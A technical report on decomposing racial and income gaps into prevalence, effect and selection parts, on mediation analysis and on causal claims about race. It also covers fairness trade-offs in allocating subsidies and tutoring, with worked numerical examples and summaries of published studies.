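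The selection part compares the two groups' targeting, so it can be zero when both are well targeted. Suppose half of b would gain 150 and half would gain 50, and the rule gives the subsidy to 80% of the high-gain half and to nobody else. The subsidy still reaches 40% of b, but b's average rises to 340. The gap returns to 70, and each group averages 20 more than it would under a lottery. This is a much better way to remove the selection part than reshuffling recipients in w, which would lower w's average by 20 and do nothing for b. Yu and Elwert similarly suggest that cheap information might help students from poorer families make better choices about college.

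Selection on gains is hard to measure. Yu and Elwert's estimators detect it only through recorded characteristics. If the records do not distinguish the two halves of w, an analyst who assumes that receipt is random will estimate a gain of 183 for w and a selection part of zero, the same mistake as in the regression. If the records do distinguish them, the analyst still cannot observe what people in the high-gain half would earn without the subsidy, because all of them have it. Researchers can measure how well a rule targets the subsidy only if the rule makes some mistakes.

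### Comparing people who are alike

A decision-maker may think some differences in access are legitimate. For example, a hospital should treat sicker patients more often, even if one group is sicker. For such cases, Yu and Elwert offer a conditional version of their decomposition, which compares members of w and b who are alike on a chosen set of characteristics, Q. The conditional prevalence part is the difference in shares at each value of Q, multiplied by b's gain there and averaged over the members of b. The conditional effect part is the difference in gains at each value of Q, multiplied by w's share there and averaged over the members of w. The conditional selection part captures targeting among people with the same Q. A fifth part, the Q-distribution part, is what the resource contributes to the gap through the groups' different distributions of Q.

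In the family income example from the previous section, the subsidy adds 180 for people from better-off families and 80 for everyone else. 70% of w but only 20% of b come from better-off families, and a lottery gives the subsidy to 60% of w and 40% of b. If Q is family background, the conditional prevalence part is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The conditional effect part is zero because w and b gain equally once we hold family background fixed. The conditional selection part is also zero. The Q-distribution part is 0.6 × (180 × 0.5 − 80 × 0.5) = 30, where 0.5 is the difference between the groups in the share from better-off families. With the baseline of 20, the total is still 70.

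The 30 that was attributed to unequal effects is now attributed to unequal family backgrounds, and both descriptions are correct. An analyst who reports only the conditional effect part, which is zero, and calls the programme neutral leaves out the largest part of the gap.

### Equalising access in one step

Much of the causal work on this question uses a simpler, two-part split. The researcher imagines giving each member of the disadvantaged group a random draw from the advantaged group's distribution of the resource, then divides the gap into the part this would remove and the part that would remain. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) traces the split to VanderWeele and Robinson, who suggested in 2014 that researchers studying racial gaps imagine intervening on something changeable, such as access to treatment. Jackson and VanderWeele formalised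 it in 2018.

Yu and Elwert object that the imagined intervention equalises the groups' shares but also randomises who gets the resource within the disadvantaged group. In the well-targeted version of b, 40% receive the subsidy and the average income is 340. If w uses a lottery and averages 390, the gap is 50. Giving every member of b a 60% chance of a subsidy leaves b's average at 280 + 0.6 × 100 = 340, because the extra subsidies add 20 and the loss of targeting subtracts 20. A researcher would conclude that equalising access does not reduce the gap, although unequal access accounts for 20 of it. The split can even attribute a non-zero amount to unequal access when the groups already have equal shares.

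A variant that the sociologist Ian Lundberg published in 2024 gives both groups random draws from the whole population's distribution. With two groups of equal size, this would lower the gap in the same example from 50 to 45. Equal shares would narrow the gap by 25, but worse targeting in b would widen it by 20, so this variant also mixes prevalence with selection.

The objection matters less if the question is about random assignment. Lundberg (2025), in *The Causal Impact of Segregation on a Disparity*, asks how much occupational segregation contributes to racial gaps in work-limiting disability. The data cover 244,224 employed people in the United States without such a disability and record whether they reported one a year later. The hypothetical rule gives people with the same education the same chance of each occupation, whatever their race. With 451 occupations, there is no single "share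 treated" to put into the four-part formula, which Yu and Elwert have worked out only for yes-or-no resources. Lundberg notes that the rule would leave some segregation in place because education is unequal.

Several recent studies of race and health take the equalising approach. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (2026) examines how the racial gap in uncontrolled high blood pressure within a large healthcare system would change if there were no racial disparity in how often doctors step up treatment. Doctors presumably step up treatment more for patients who need it, so it matters whether such a study holds medical need fixed, as the conditional version of the approach allows. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies a similar idea to medical spending, after standardising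 the groups on characteristics such as age, sex and region. *Socioeconomic Mobility and Black–White Health Disparities in Midlife*, a 2026 conference paper, is closer to the distinction between prevalence and effect. It examines whether Black and white Americans differ in midlife health because their incomes changed differently between generations, or because the same income change affected their health differently.

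### College and the incomes of rich and poor children

Yu and Elwert (2025, *Annals of Applied Statistics*) applied the four-part decomposition to a real gap. The resource was a college degree, and the groups were people with high-income and low-income parents. Yu's R package *cdgd* (2025) computes the decomposition.

Yu and Elwert used data on 2,008 people from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which follows Americans born between 1957 and 1964. These people were aged 14 to 17 in 1979 and had finished high school by 29. Yu and Elwert compared those from the top 40% of family incomes with those from the bottom 40%, adjusting for family size. The outcome is a person's own income rank between the ages of 35 and 44, on a scale from 0 to 100. The resource is a degree by age 29, which 34% of the richer group and 9% of the poorer group had. They adjusted for 19 background characteristics,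 including test scores, parents' education and whether the person expected to get a degree, and repeated the analysis with three kinds of machine learning and with conventional regression models.

The richer group ended up 21 percentiles higher. The table splits this gap, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Percentile points | Neural networks | Gradient boosting | Random forests | Regression models |
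|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.8 (16.3 to 21.3) | 18.8 (16.2 to 21.3) | 18.3 (15.9 to 20.7) | 18.7 (16.2 to 21.2) |
| Prevalence | 3.1 (1.2 to 5.0) | 2.8 (1.1 to 4.5) | 2.9 (0.9 to 4.9) | 3.6 (1.4 to 5.9) |
| Effect | 0.7 (−2.1 to 3.5) | 0.9 (−1.7 to 3.5) | 0.8 (−2.0 to 3.6) | −0.8 (−4.0 to 2.4) |
| Selection | −1.7 (−3.1 to −0.2) | −1.4 (−2.6 to −0.2) | −1.0 (−2.0 to −0.1) | −0.6 (−2.0 to 0.9) |

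Nearly 90% of the gap would exist even if nobody finished college. Unequal graduation rates account for about 15% of it. Unequal effects contribute close to zero, since by the neural network estimates a degree raises income by 14.5 percentiles in the richer group and 12.3 in the poorer one. But the intervals are wide, and unequal effects could contribute as much as unequal graduation rates. These data don't establish that rich and poor children gain equally from college.

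The selection part is negative, so it narrows the gap. If colleges gave the same number of degrees at random within each group, the gap would grow by around 7%. Yu and Elwert find positive selection among poorer children, who seem to finish college when they benefit from it, and negative selection among richer children. Most of the narrowing comes from the richer group. In the neural network estimates, the covariance is −1.4 in the richer group and only 0.2 in the poorer group, where the interval includes zero. Dividing −1.4 by the richer group's graduation rate implies that its graduates gained about 4 percentiles less from a degree than the average member of that group would have. This fits an older idea, which Yu and Elwert cite, that children of well-off parents go to college partly because it is the norm.

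The selection result is fragile. The machine learning intervals only just exclude zero, and the regression interval includes it. Yu and Elwert also calculated how strong an unrecorded influence on both graduation and income would have to be to overturn their findings. For the prevalence part, it would have to be about three times as strong as the person's own expectation of getting a degree, which is reassuring. The calculation can't be used to check the selection part, because it assumes that the unrecorded influence adds as much to income with a degree as without one. The obvious worry is that some students know something about their own prospects that the survey did not record, and the calculation assumes there are no such students.

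Equalising access in one step gives 2.9 percentile points with the neural network estimates, compared with 3.1 for the prevalence part. With the other three models, the one-step figure is also at most 0.4 points below the prevalence part. The one-step figure mixes prevalence with selection, but this has little effect here because there is so little selection among poorer children.

For the conditional version, Yu and Elwert set Q to a score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which people in the survey took in 1980. Equalising graduation rates among people with the same score would close only 3% to 6% of the gap. The conditional effect and selection parts are both negative, but their intervals include zero. Another 3.0 to 4.7 points come from differences in the scores, which are strongly associated with parents' income, finishing college and the gain from a degree. The neural network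 interval for this part also includes zero.

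## How is the interaction told apart from a direct effect of group membership?

The four-part decomposition describes a gap between groups without claiming that group membership caused any of it. For example, the children of rich parents may earn more because their parents were better educated, not because of the money. People who study discrimination often want to know how much of the gap group membership causes directly and how much it causes through the resource. They usually use mediation analysis, which treats group membership as an exposure (a possible cause) and the resource as a mediator (something the exposure influences and that in turn influences the outcome).

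### Splitting the effect of group membership

As before, Y(a, s) is what a person would earn with resource a as a member of group s. We also need A(s), which is 1 if the person would receive the subsidy as a member of s and 0 if not. The total effect of belonging to w instead of b is the average difference between Y(A(w), w) and Y(A(b), b). Yu and Elwert compare their own method with a split of this effect that VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen published in 2014. It has three parts:

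- controlled direct effect = E[Y(0, w) − Y(0, b)]
- pure indirect effect = E[(Y(1, b) − Y(0, b)) × (A(w) − A(b))]
- portion attributable to interaction = E[A(w) × (Y(1, w) − Y(0, w) − Y(1, b) + Y(0, b))]

The controlled direct effect is what changing a person's group would do if nobody had the subsidy. The pure indirect effect is what the change would do by altering who gets the subsidy, if the subsidy had the effect it has in group b. The last part is the additional effect the subsidy has in group w compared with group b, counted only for people who would receive it in w.

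Suppose a coin toss had assigned each person in the housing example to group w or b, and a lottery within each group had allocated the subsidy. The controlled direct effect is then 300 − 280 = 20, the pure indirect effect is 100 × 0.2 = 20, and the portion attributable to interaction is 0.6 × 50 = 30. The three sum to the gap of 70.

The 30 has two parts. In w, 60% would get the subsidy, and 40 of those 60 percentage points would remain under b's share. They contribute 0.4 × 50 = 20, the reference interaction. The other 20 points exist only because w gets more subsidies. They contribute 0.2 × 50 = 10, the mediated interaction, which is the corner of the rectangle in the previous section.

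### What a "natural" direct effect contains

Many mediation studies report a natural direct effect instead of a controlled one. This is the effect of changing a person's group while leaving them with whatever resource they would have had in their original group. In the housing example, members of w would average 300 + 0.4 × 150 = 360 if 40% of them had the subsidy, as in b. Members of b average 320, so the natural direct effect is 40. It is twice the controlled direct effect because the 40% of people with the subsidy would gain 50 more from it, on average, in w than in b.

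The size of a direct effect therefore depends on where the researcher holds the resource:

| Resource held at | Average in w | Average in b | Direct effect | Interaction inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the subsidy (controlled) | 300 | 280 | 20 | 0 |
| What each person would get in b (natural) | 360 | 320 | 40 | 20 |
| What each person would get in w (natural) | 390 | 340 | 50 | 30 |
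| Everybody has the subsidy (controlled) | 450 | 380 | 70 | 50 |

A study of this programme might report a direct effect of race of 40 and an indirect effect through the subsidy of 30. Both figures would be correct, but a reader would probably conclude that the programme accounts for 30 of the gap, when withdrawing it would remove 50. The other 20 is the reference interaction, which is counted in the direct effect. Only the controlled direct effect with the resource set to zero excludes the interaction completely.

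Researchers still use natural effects because a natural direct effect and the matching indirect effect always add up to the total effect, and because some mediators, such as blood pressure, have no sensible zero. A subsidy does have one, and for an audit of an allocation rule the controlled effect at zero seems clearly better. It also does not require the researcher to know which subsidy a person would have received in the other group.

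### When these parts match the parts of an observed gap

The 20, 20 and 30 equal the baseline, prevalence and effect parts in the previous section. Yu and Elwert show that this match depends on "very strong" assumptions.

Group membership must be unrelated to what people would earn and to whether they would receive the subsidy, as if a coin toss had decided it. Assigning people to the group they already belong to must leave average incomes and shares unchanged. And what a person would earn in either group, with or without the subsidy, must be unrelated to whether that person would receive it in either group. Statisticians call this last condition cross-world independence because it relates what would happen to the same person in two situations that can't both occur, so no data could confirm it.

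Cross-world independence also rules out selection on gains. Suppose the subsidy in w goes mostly to the people who gain most, as in one version of the previous section's example, and everyone in w would have gained exactly 100 as a member of b. The subsidy adds 110 to w's average, and the same subsidies would have added 60 at b's gain, so the portion attributable to interaction is now 110 − 60 = 50. Yu and Elwert's method divides this 50 into an effect part of 30 and a selection part of 20. The mediation formula combines the two parts, so an analyst who uses it could mistake good targeting in w for a larger gain in w.

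Instead of assuming that the resource was assigned at random, most mediation studies adjust for people's background. This still requires measuring every common cause of the resource and the outcome. To separate natural direct and indirect effects, these studies usually also assume that group membership influenced none of those common causes. That is hard to believe for race, because race affects schooling, which affects both who applies for a subsidy and what people earn.

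### Direct, indirect and spurious paths

Without random assignment, groups can differ for reasons that group membership did not cause. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) offers a template for such cases, called the standard fairness model. It sorts all recorded variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators, and confounders. The attribute may influence the mediators, such as education. It does not influence the confounders, such as age, but may be associated with them. The attribute can be linked to the outcome by a direct path, which is an arrow from one to the other, by indirect paths through the mediators, and by spurious paths through the confounders.

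One example is COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict whether people will reoffend. It labels non-white people high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. The indirect path runs through earlier offences and the severity of the charge, and the spurious path runs through age and sex. The direct path is any effect race has on the label apart from these.

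The template is easy to use because an analyst does not need to know how the variables within each set affect one another. But the analyst must still sort the variables into sets, and the sorting can determine the result. Plečko and Bareinboim mention ZIP code as a possible confounder. Treating it as one in a housing programme would be a mistake if discrimination shaped where families live, because the analyst would then classify an effect of race as spurious.

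The graph also does not reveal interactions, as Plečko and Bareinboim's example of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, shows. Men were 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted than women. In a simple model that fits this figure, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, and applying to science raises anyone's chance of admission from 10% to 80%. The gap is 0.2 × 70 = 14 points, all of it indirect. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the same graph also fits a model in which only men benefit from applying to science. If, for example, applying to science raises men's chance from 10% to 30% and leaves women's at 10%, the gap is again 0.7 × 20 = 14 points, but it now consists entirely of interaction.

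If we take arts and humanities as the zero level, the controlled direct effect of being male is zero in both models, even though the science departments favour men in the second. A controlled direct effect of zero means only that there is no difference at the level where the analyst held the mediator. Discrimination may still occur at other levels, so an auditor should check those too. Admission rates by sex and department would distinguish the two models.

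### Testing whether the paths interact

*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) extends this template with terms for interactions between paths and tests of whether those terms are zero. It starts from the observed gap rather than the total effect, so that spurious differences count. The simplest version has five terms. The direct and indirect effects are averages over the disadvantaged group, and the spurious effect is the gap that would remain if everyone were treated as a member of that group. The direct–indirect interaction measures how much the direct effect changes when the mediator shifts from its level in b to its level in w. The total–spurious interaction measures how much the effect of group membership differs between people actually in w and those in b.

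Two versions of the housing example have the same group averages. In one, employers discriminate. In the other, only family background matters, and w has more better-off families because of where people's grandparents settled. Applying Plečko's formulas to both, and treating the baseline gap of 20 as a direct effect of race, gives:

| Part of the gap | Employers discriminate | Family background matters |
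|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 40 | 20 |
| Indirect effect | 20 | 20 |
| Spurious effect | 0 | 20 |
| Direct–indirect interaction | 10 | 0 |
| Total–spurious interaction | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 70 |

The method distinguishes the interaction from a direct effect of group membership, provided the analyst has recorded family background and classified it correctly. This is an advantage over a plain comparison of gains, which finds a difference of 50 in both cases.

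However, the interaction in the first column is only 10, because the direct effect here is a natural one, which already includes the reference interaction of 20. Plečko counts an interaction between the direct and indirect paths only if the outcome depends jointly on the attribute and the mediator and the attribute also influences the mediator. If the subsidy went to half of each group, the indirect path would disappear and so would the interaction. The gap of 45 would all count as direct under this method, although 25 of it comes from unequal gains. Plečko's tests are sound for determining whether paths interact, but they do not test whether a resource helps one group more than another.

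The procedure estimates each interaction term from observational data with gradient boosting, a machine learning method that combines many small decision trees. It fits the models on nine tenths of the data, applies them to the remaining tenth, and repeats this with a different tenth each time until it has covered everyone. It then corrects the estimate for bias and tests whether it differs from zero. If the paths do not interact, the true value of the term is zero, so an estimate that is clearly not zero is evidence of an interaction. However, a true value of zero does not rule out an interaction. Plečko constructs a case in which the interaction is +1 for half the people and −1 for the other half, so the average is zero and the test cannot detect the interaction.

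When a test does not reject an interaction of zero, Plečko recommends dropping the interaction to make the decomposition easier to read. In the version with discriminating employers, the remaining parts would then add up to 60 instead of 70. That discrepancy may be tolerable in exploratory work, but I would not expect an auditor to accept it, since small samples make such an omission more likely.

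Plečko first tried the tests on simulated data from five invented models, with samples of 500 to 8,000. False alarms occurred at about the intended rate, and the tests detected more of the real interactions in larger samples, though some remained undetectable even at 8,000. Plečko then ran five tests on each of ten real datasets. Ten of the 50 tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone, and three remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

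Only four of the ten datasets have race or sex as the attribute. In these four, 4 of 20 tests were significant before the correction. Two were in US census data on sex and income, and two were in records from a Boston hospital on race and deaths in intensive care. COMPAS and a Taiwanese dataset on sex and credit card default had none. The census result is closest to our subject because the direct effect of sex on income appears to depend on education and employment, which the model treats as consequences of sex.

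Plečko concludes that analysts may often be able to use the simpler decomposition. The results support this only weakly. Plečko notes that the tests were not the most powerful available, and a test may find nothing because it has too little data. The mediators were also factors such as education and illness, not a resource allocated by a rule.

### Can group membership be a cause?

Every formula in this section except the observed gap uses Y(a, s) for both groups, and so refers to what the same person would earn as a member of the other group. This way of thinking is common. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the social sciences, computer science and US law all rely on the idea that discrimination requires a protected attribute to cause worse treatment, but the idea is hard to make precise.

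Holland (1986) objected that "not everything can be a 'cause'" in the potential outcomes model, because defining an effect requires a unit that could have received either treatment. He later wrote, in a sentence quoted in the online methods text *Causes*, that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess". A person can get a subsidy or not get one, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the same person to have been of another race, and therefore what the 20 in a controlled direct effect is an average of.

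The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow accept this problem and add two more, which they list for students in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen 2025). The first problem is that everything is "post-treatment" with race, meaning that race came before it and may have shaped it. An analyst who adjusts for schooling, income and address to compare otherwise similar people of different races therefore removes part of the effect of race. The second is that race is unstable, since its meaning varies between people, places and periods.

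*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) describes Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's view that some features are part of what it is to belong to a social category. These constitutive features define the category and are not later effects of it. If a family's economic history is partly what race consists of, no arrow between the two in a causal graph would be correct. Nor could an analyst switch race and hold that history fixed, because this would be like changing a triangle's number of sides while keeping it a triangle.

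I find this objection harder to answer than Holland's. A cleverer experiment might get around the difficulty of manipulating race, but no experiment can separate things that belong together by definition. How far the objection applies depends on which features are part of race by definition, and people disagree about that. Family wealth might be, but days in a training programme surely are not.

### Studying perceived membership

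One reply is to replace group membership with a cause that a researcher can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* discusses the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring, and suggests that the claim is more plausibly about employers' beliefs. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers the same made-up résumés under different names, some suggesting a white applicant and some a Black one, and compared how many received calls.

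Researchers could extend this design to the housing example by varying both the name and the address on each résumé, then testing whether a better address increases calls more for applicants with white-sounding names. A larger increase for those applicants would be a causal interaction, in VanderWeele's sense, between perceived race and neighbourhood, and it might explain part of the extra 50.

But it would be an interaction in phone calls, not in ten years of income. Perception experiments study one decision at a time and leave out people's earlier experiences, including their education and savings, which may be where most of the unequal gain arises. They also do not fully escape the objection. According to the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), Hu criticizes the résumé study itself, arguing that switching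 race while holding all qualifications constant is incoherent. It is also hard to decide what counts as a signal of race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* defends experiments of this kind but concedes that the choice depends partly on sociological and normative questions.

Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, keep the attribute as a cause and change what the researcher holds fixed. In their example, a university denies tenure to Clara, a mother who has published 12 papers. The usual comparison is with Mike, who also has 12 papers and was also turned down, so her discrimination claim fails. If motherhood reduces the number of papers an academic publishes, the appropriate comparison might be Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure. This responds to Kohler-Hausmann's complaint that race or sex affects everything else about a person. However, it requires a full causal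 model of how sex affects publications, the sort of model that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distrust. Álvarez and Ruggieri claim only that their comparison has a different target, not that it is better.

### Leaving the group out of the causal model

Yu and Elwert avoid the dispute by treating only the resource as a cause. They define the gap as a descriptive difference between two groups, and all their assumptions concern who receives the resource. They argue that such gaps matter whatever their origin. People worry about the income difference between the children of rich and poor parents whether parental income causes it or is only correlated with parents' education and race.

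This approach does not show why the groups differ. The baseline part is not a direct effect of group membership, because it mixes direct and spurious paths. The effect part, like any measure of effect modification, is enough for deciding how to hand out subsidies, but it does not show whether discrimination causes the unequal gains, which a court would want to know. The approach also fits with *Causal Agnosticism about Race*, which holds that the conditions for inferring a cause often fail for race, so it is reasonable not to judge whether race is a cause.

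Bynum and colleagues apply the same idea to the design of interventions. They treat a social category as a partition of people into groups whose members need not share any attribute. Their causal model includes the intervention and its effect within each group, but no variable for race or sex. The analyst measures the gap between the groups directly and looks for the intervention that narrows it most. The model still cannot include two features that define each other, so the approach reduces the constitutive problem but does not remove it.

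A city that used this approach could estimate a subsidy's effect in group w and in group b, and use those estimates to decide who gets it. It could not calculate how much a particular resident of w benefits from being in w, because that depends on the outcome the same resident would have had in b. Kusner and colleagues' rule for allocating subsidies limits this benefit, so a planner applying it has to accept race as a cause.

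## What happens to the gap when the total is maximised, or shares are made equal?

Suppose the city has estimated that the housing subsidy raises income by 150 in group w and 100 in group b. The groups are the same size, and the city can afford to subsidise half of all residents. It could allocate the subsidies to maximise total income, or it could subsidise the same share of each group. Assume for now that it can't tell who within a group would gain most, so it picks recipients within each group by lottery.

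### Five ways to hand out the same subsidies

| Rule | Share of w / b | Average in w | Average in b | Gap | Average of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total income | 100% / 0% | 450 | 280 | 170 | 365 |
| The original rule | 60% / 40% | 390 | 320 | 70 | 355 |
| Equal shares | 50% / 50% | 375 | 330 | 45 | 352.5 |
| Equal average gains | 40% / 60% | 360 | 340 | 20 | 350 |
| Equal average incomes | 32% / 68% | 348 | 348 | 0 | 348 |

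A subsidy always adds 50 less in b than in w. A city that wants the largest total therefore subsidises everyone in w before anyone in b. It has money for only half the residents, so nobody in b gets a subsidy and the gap grows from 20 to 170. This happens even if the city does not favour w, because discrimination by employers lowers the return on subsidies in b and the city funds the residents with the highest return first.

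The gap is largest when the budget covers half of residents. With money for a tenth of residents, the same rule would subsidise 20% of w and produce a gap of 50. Beyond half, extra subsidies go to b, and the gap shrinks to 70 when everybody has one.

Equal shares reduce the gap to 45. Moving one percentage point of share from w to b narrows the gap by 2.5 and lowers average income by 0.25, whatever the city's starting shares. Narrowing the gap by 10 therefore always lowers average income by 1, and going from the top row of the table to the bottom lowers it by 17 out of 365.

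He and Guo (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, describe the same dilemma in a school with too few places in its extra classes. If one racial group responds more to the classes and already scores better, giving the places to the students expected to benefit most widens the gap, while filling them at random wastes some of the benefit.

The dilemma eases when the group that is behind gains more. In American data on school funding and test scores, He and Guo found that counties with a high percentage of Black families responded more to extra money, so a policy that tended to give them more could both raise scores and reduce the disparity. But maximising the total gives the resource to whoever gains most, regardless of the gap, so it can push the group that was behind past the other. If the gains in the housing example were swapped, b would get every subsidy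 and end up 130 ahead.

### What the city knows about individuals

The extreme result in the top row depends on the lottery. In one version of the example, half of w would gain 200 and half 100, while half of b would gain 150 and half 50. To maximise the total, a city that could tell these people apart would subsidise the high-gain half of each group, because a gain of 150 in b is larger than a gain of 100 in w. The averages would be 400 and 355. The gap of 45 is the same as under equal shares by lottery, but both groups' averages are 25 higher.

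Better information can also open a gap between groups that benefit equally on average. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) simulated 3,000 applicants for three services. Each service helped both groups equally on average, but benefits varied more from person to person in one group. Maximising the total benefit gave 65% of the more varied group the service that suited them best, compared with 46% of the other group, because the people with the most to gain were mostly in the more varied group.

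In practice the city may know much less than this. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares helping the people at highest risk with helping those who would gain most. Targeting by gain did better unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of how much they would benefit. But real datasets can hold too little information to predict individual gains reliably, so part of this advantage comes from simulating more accurate estimates than the data support.

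### When the resource comes in amounts

A subsidy is all or nothing, so the total-maximising rule goes to an extreme. Most divisible resources, such as hours of tutoring, help less with each extra unit. Suppose a tutor has 13 hours to divide between two students. With *a* hours, the student from group w gains 15√a points on a test and the student from group b gains 10√a.

The marginal gain is what a little more tutoring would add, per hour, given the hours a student already has. It is the derivative of the gain, 7.5/√a for w and 5/√a for b. If the marginal gains differ, the tutor can raise the total by moving time to the student whose marginal gain is higher. The total is therefore largest when they are equal:

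7.5/√a_w = 5/√a_b, so √a_w = 1.5 × √a_b, and a_w = 2.25 × a_b

With 13 hours to share, w gets 9 and b gets 4. Both marginal gains are then 2.5 points per hour.

| Rule | Hours for w / b | Gain in w | Gain in b | Difference | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 9 / 4 | 45 | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| Equal hours | 6.5 / 6.5 | 38.2 | 25.5 | 12.7 | 63.7 |
| Equal gains | 4 / 9 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

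Under the total-maximising rule, the student from w gains 45 and the student from b gains 20. Moving another hour from b to w would still lower the total slightly, from 65 to 64.8, because the first hours with a student do the most good. Giving w all 13 hours would produce a total of only 54. An evaluation that reports each group's average gain from a programme can therefore mislead a planner deciding where the next hour or dollar should go.

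With equal hours, the marginal gain is 2.9 for w and 2.0 for b, so the total gain is below its maximum of 65, but only by 1.3 points. Equal gains lower the total by 5 points, so removing the second half of the difference in gains reduces the total about three times as much as removing the first half. If the student from w had also started 20 points ahead, equal final scores would require about one hour for w and 12 for b, and the total gain would fall to 49. With the subsidies, by contrast, each step towards equality lowered the total by the same amount.

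### The price of fairness

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) measures this loss as the share of the largest possible total that a fair allocation gives up, and calls that share the price of fairness. For the two students, the price of fairness is 5/65, or 7.7%, with equal gains and 1.9% with equal hours.

The price of fairness, as a percentage, depends on what counts towards the total. The best use of the housing subsidies adds 75 per resident, and the rule with equal average gains adds 60, so the price of that rule is 20%. If the total is average income, which is 365 under the best use and 350 under the equal-gains rule, the price is 4%. Both figures are correct, so anyone quoting a price of fairness should say whether the total includes what people would have had without the subsidies.

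*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) shows that, in principle, a fair allocation among many recipients can lose almost all of the maximum total gain. The loss is greatest when one recipient could gain a great deal and everybody else very little. With only two recipients who could gain equally from having everything, one common fairness rule, proportional fairness, never reduces the total by more than 6.7%.

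Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains instead of the sum of the gains. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) places it in a family of rules with one parameter, α. At α = 0 the rule maximises the total, at α = 1 it is proportional fairness, and as α grows without limit it becomes max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off recipient as well off as possible. For the two students, these three rules give the three rows of the table. Proportional fairness yields equal hours because the logarithm turns the factors 15 and 10 into added constants, which don't affect the choice. For the same reason, it would give half the housing subsidies to each group. In these two examples, equal shares are therefore a compromise between the largest total and equal gains.

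*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) uses this family to divide a medical care budget, in continuous amounts, among patients grouped by race. Anyone using such a rule has to check how it defines a gain. Cao and colleagues apply max-min fairness to each recipient's gain as a fraction of the most that recipient could gain. The fair split for the two students is then 6.5 hours each, rather than 4 and 9, because w could gain more and is therefore entitled to a larger gain.

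Some planners can't move a resource from one group to the other. In the power plant problem from the beginning of the report, a scrubber cleans the air for every community downwind, rich or poor. Kim and colleagues' fairness constraint could only change which plants got scrubbers, so helping one subgroup always changed the other's benefit too. In their simulations, the constraint also lowered the total benefit.

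### Equal shares and equal outcomes

Jo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, prove that fairness in allocation and fairness in outcomes are usually incompatible. Fairness in allocation means that each group has the same chance of receiving each resource, and fairness in outcomes means that each group has the same average outcome under the rule.

For a yes-or-no resource that a lottery gives to a share p of each group, the reason fits in one line:

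gap = baseline gap + p × (gain in w − gain in b)

In the housing example, the gap is 20 + 50p, which is at least 20 for every possible share p. If the two groups' gains were swapped, the gap would be 20 − 50p, and equal shares would produce equal outcomes at p = 0.4, where each group averages 340. A city with money for half of its residents would have p = 0.5 instead, so outcomes would still be unequal. Apart from such coincidences, equal shares produce equal outcomes only if the groups started with the same average outcome and gain equally.

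This arithmetic uses average gains, so it doesn't account for choosing recipients by how much they would gain. A city could give a subsidy to half of each group, choosing the half that would gain most in b and choosing at random in w. That would cut the gap from 45 to 20 while keeping shares equal, but the city would be choosing recipients more carefully in one group than in the other.

Jo and colleagues also consider ranking people by a vulnerability score, a common method in homeless services. This usually produces unequal outcomes across groups, even if the score predicts risk equally well for each group, because the people at greatest risk are not always those housing helps most. Rules that use group membership as well as baseline risk and expected gains can be as fair as the available information allows.

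Someone who cares only about outcomes still has to decide what to compare them with. Mashiat and colleagues define improvement as how much better off people are than with the service that helps them least, and regret as how much worse off they are than with the service that helps them most. They prove that the difference between groups in improvement plus the difference in regret always equals the difference in how much the groups stand to gain from their best service rather than their worst. For the subsidies this sum is 50, so no rule can make both differences zero.

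Under the original 60/40 rule, members of w miss out on 0.4 × 150 = 60 on average and members of b miss out on 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the rule is perfectly fair by regret, but it favours w by 50 on improvement. Equal shares favour w by 25 on improvement and b by 25 on regret. Regret seems a poor measure of fairness when discrimination causes the unequal gains, because it counts each subsidy withheld from w as a bigger loss than one withheld from b.

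The conflict also appears in real data. Mashiat and colleagues used records on 3,375 homeless households, with estimates of each household's chance of staying out of homeless services after each of three kinds of help. The average difference in that chance between the best and worst kind of help was 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 for households with children. The actual allocation favoured one of these groups when measured by improvement and the other when measured by regret.

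### Housing homeless people in Los Angeles

Jo and colleagues also take their motivating case from homelessness, but they don't run an experiment on data. In 2018, the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority found that the city's system gave out housing at equal rates across racial groups, yet Black people in permanent supportive housing, which has no time limit and comes with support services, returned to homelessness more often.

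California Policy Lab's *Report Finds and Explores Anti-Black Racial Inequities in Who Returns to Homelessness* (2021) followed this up with records from 2010 to 2019. Black residents were 39% more likely than white residents to return to homelessness, or 19% more likely after adjusting for demographics, past homelessness, housing type and the specific programme. Residents and staff described discriminatory lease enforcement and unaddressed safety complaints. The percentages cover only people who were housed, so they don't establish that the housing did less for Black residents, who may have faced a higher risk of homelessness without it.

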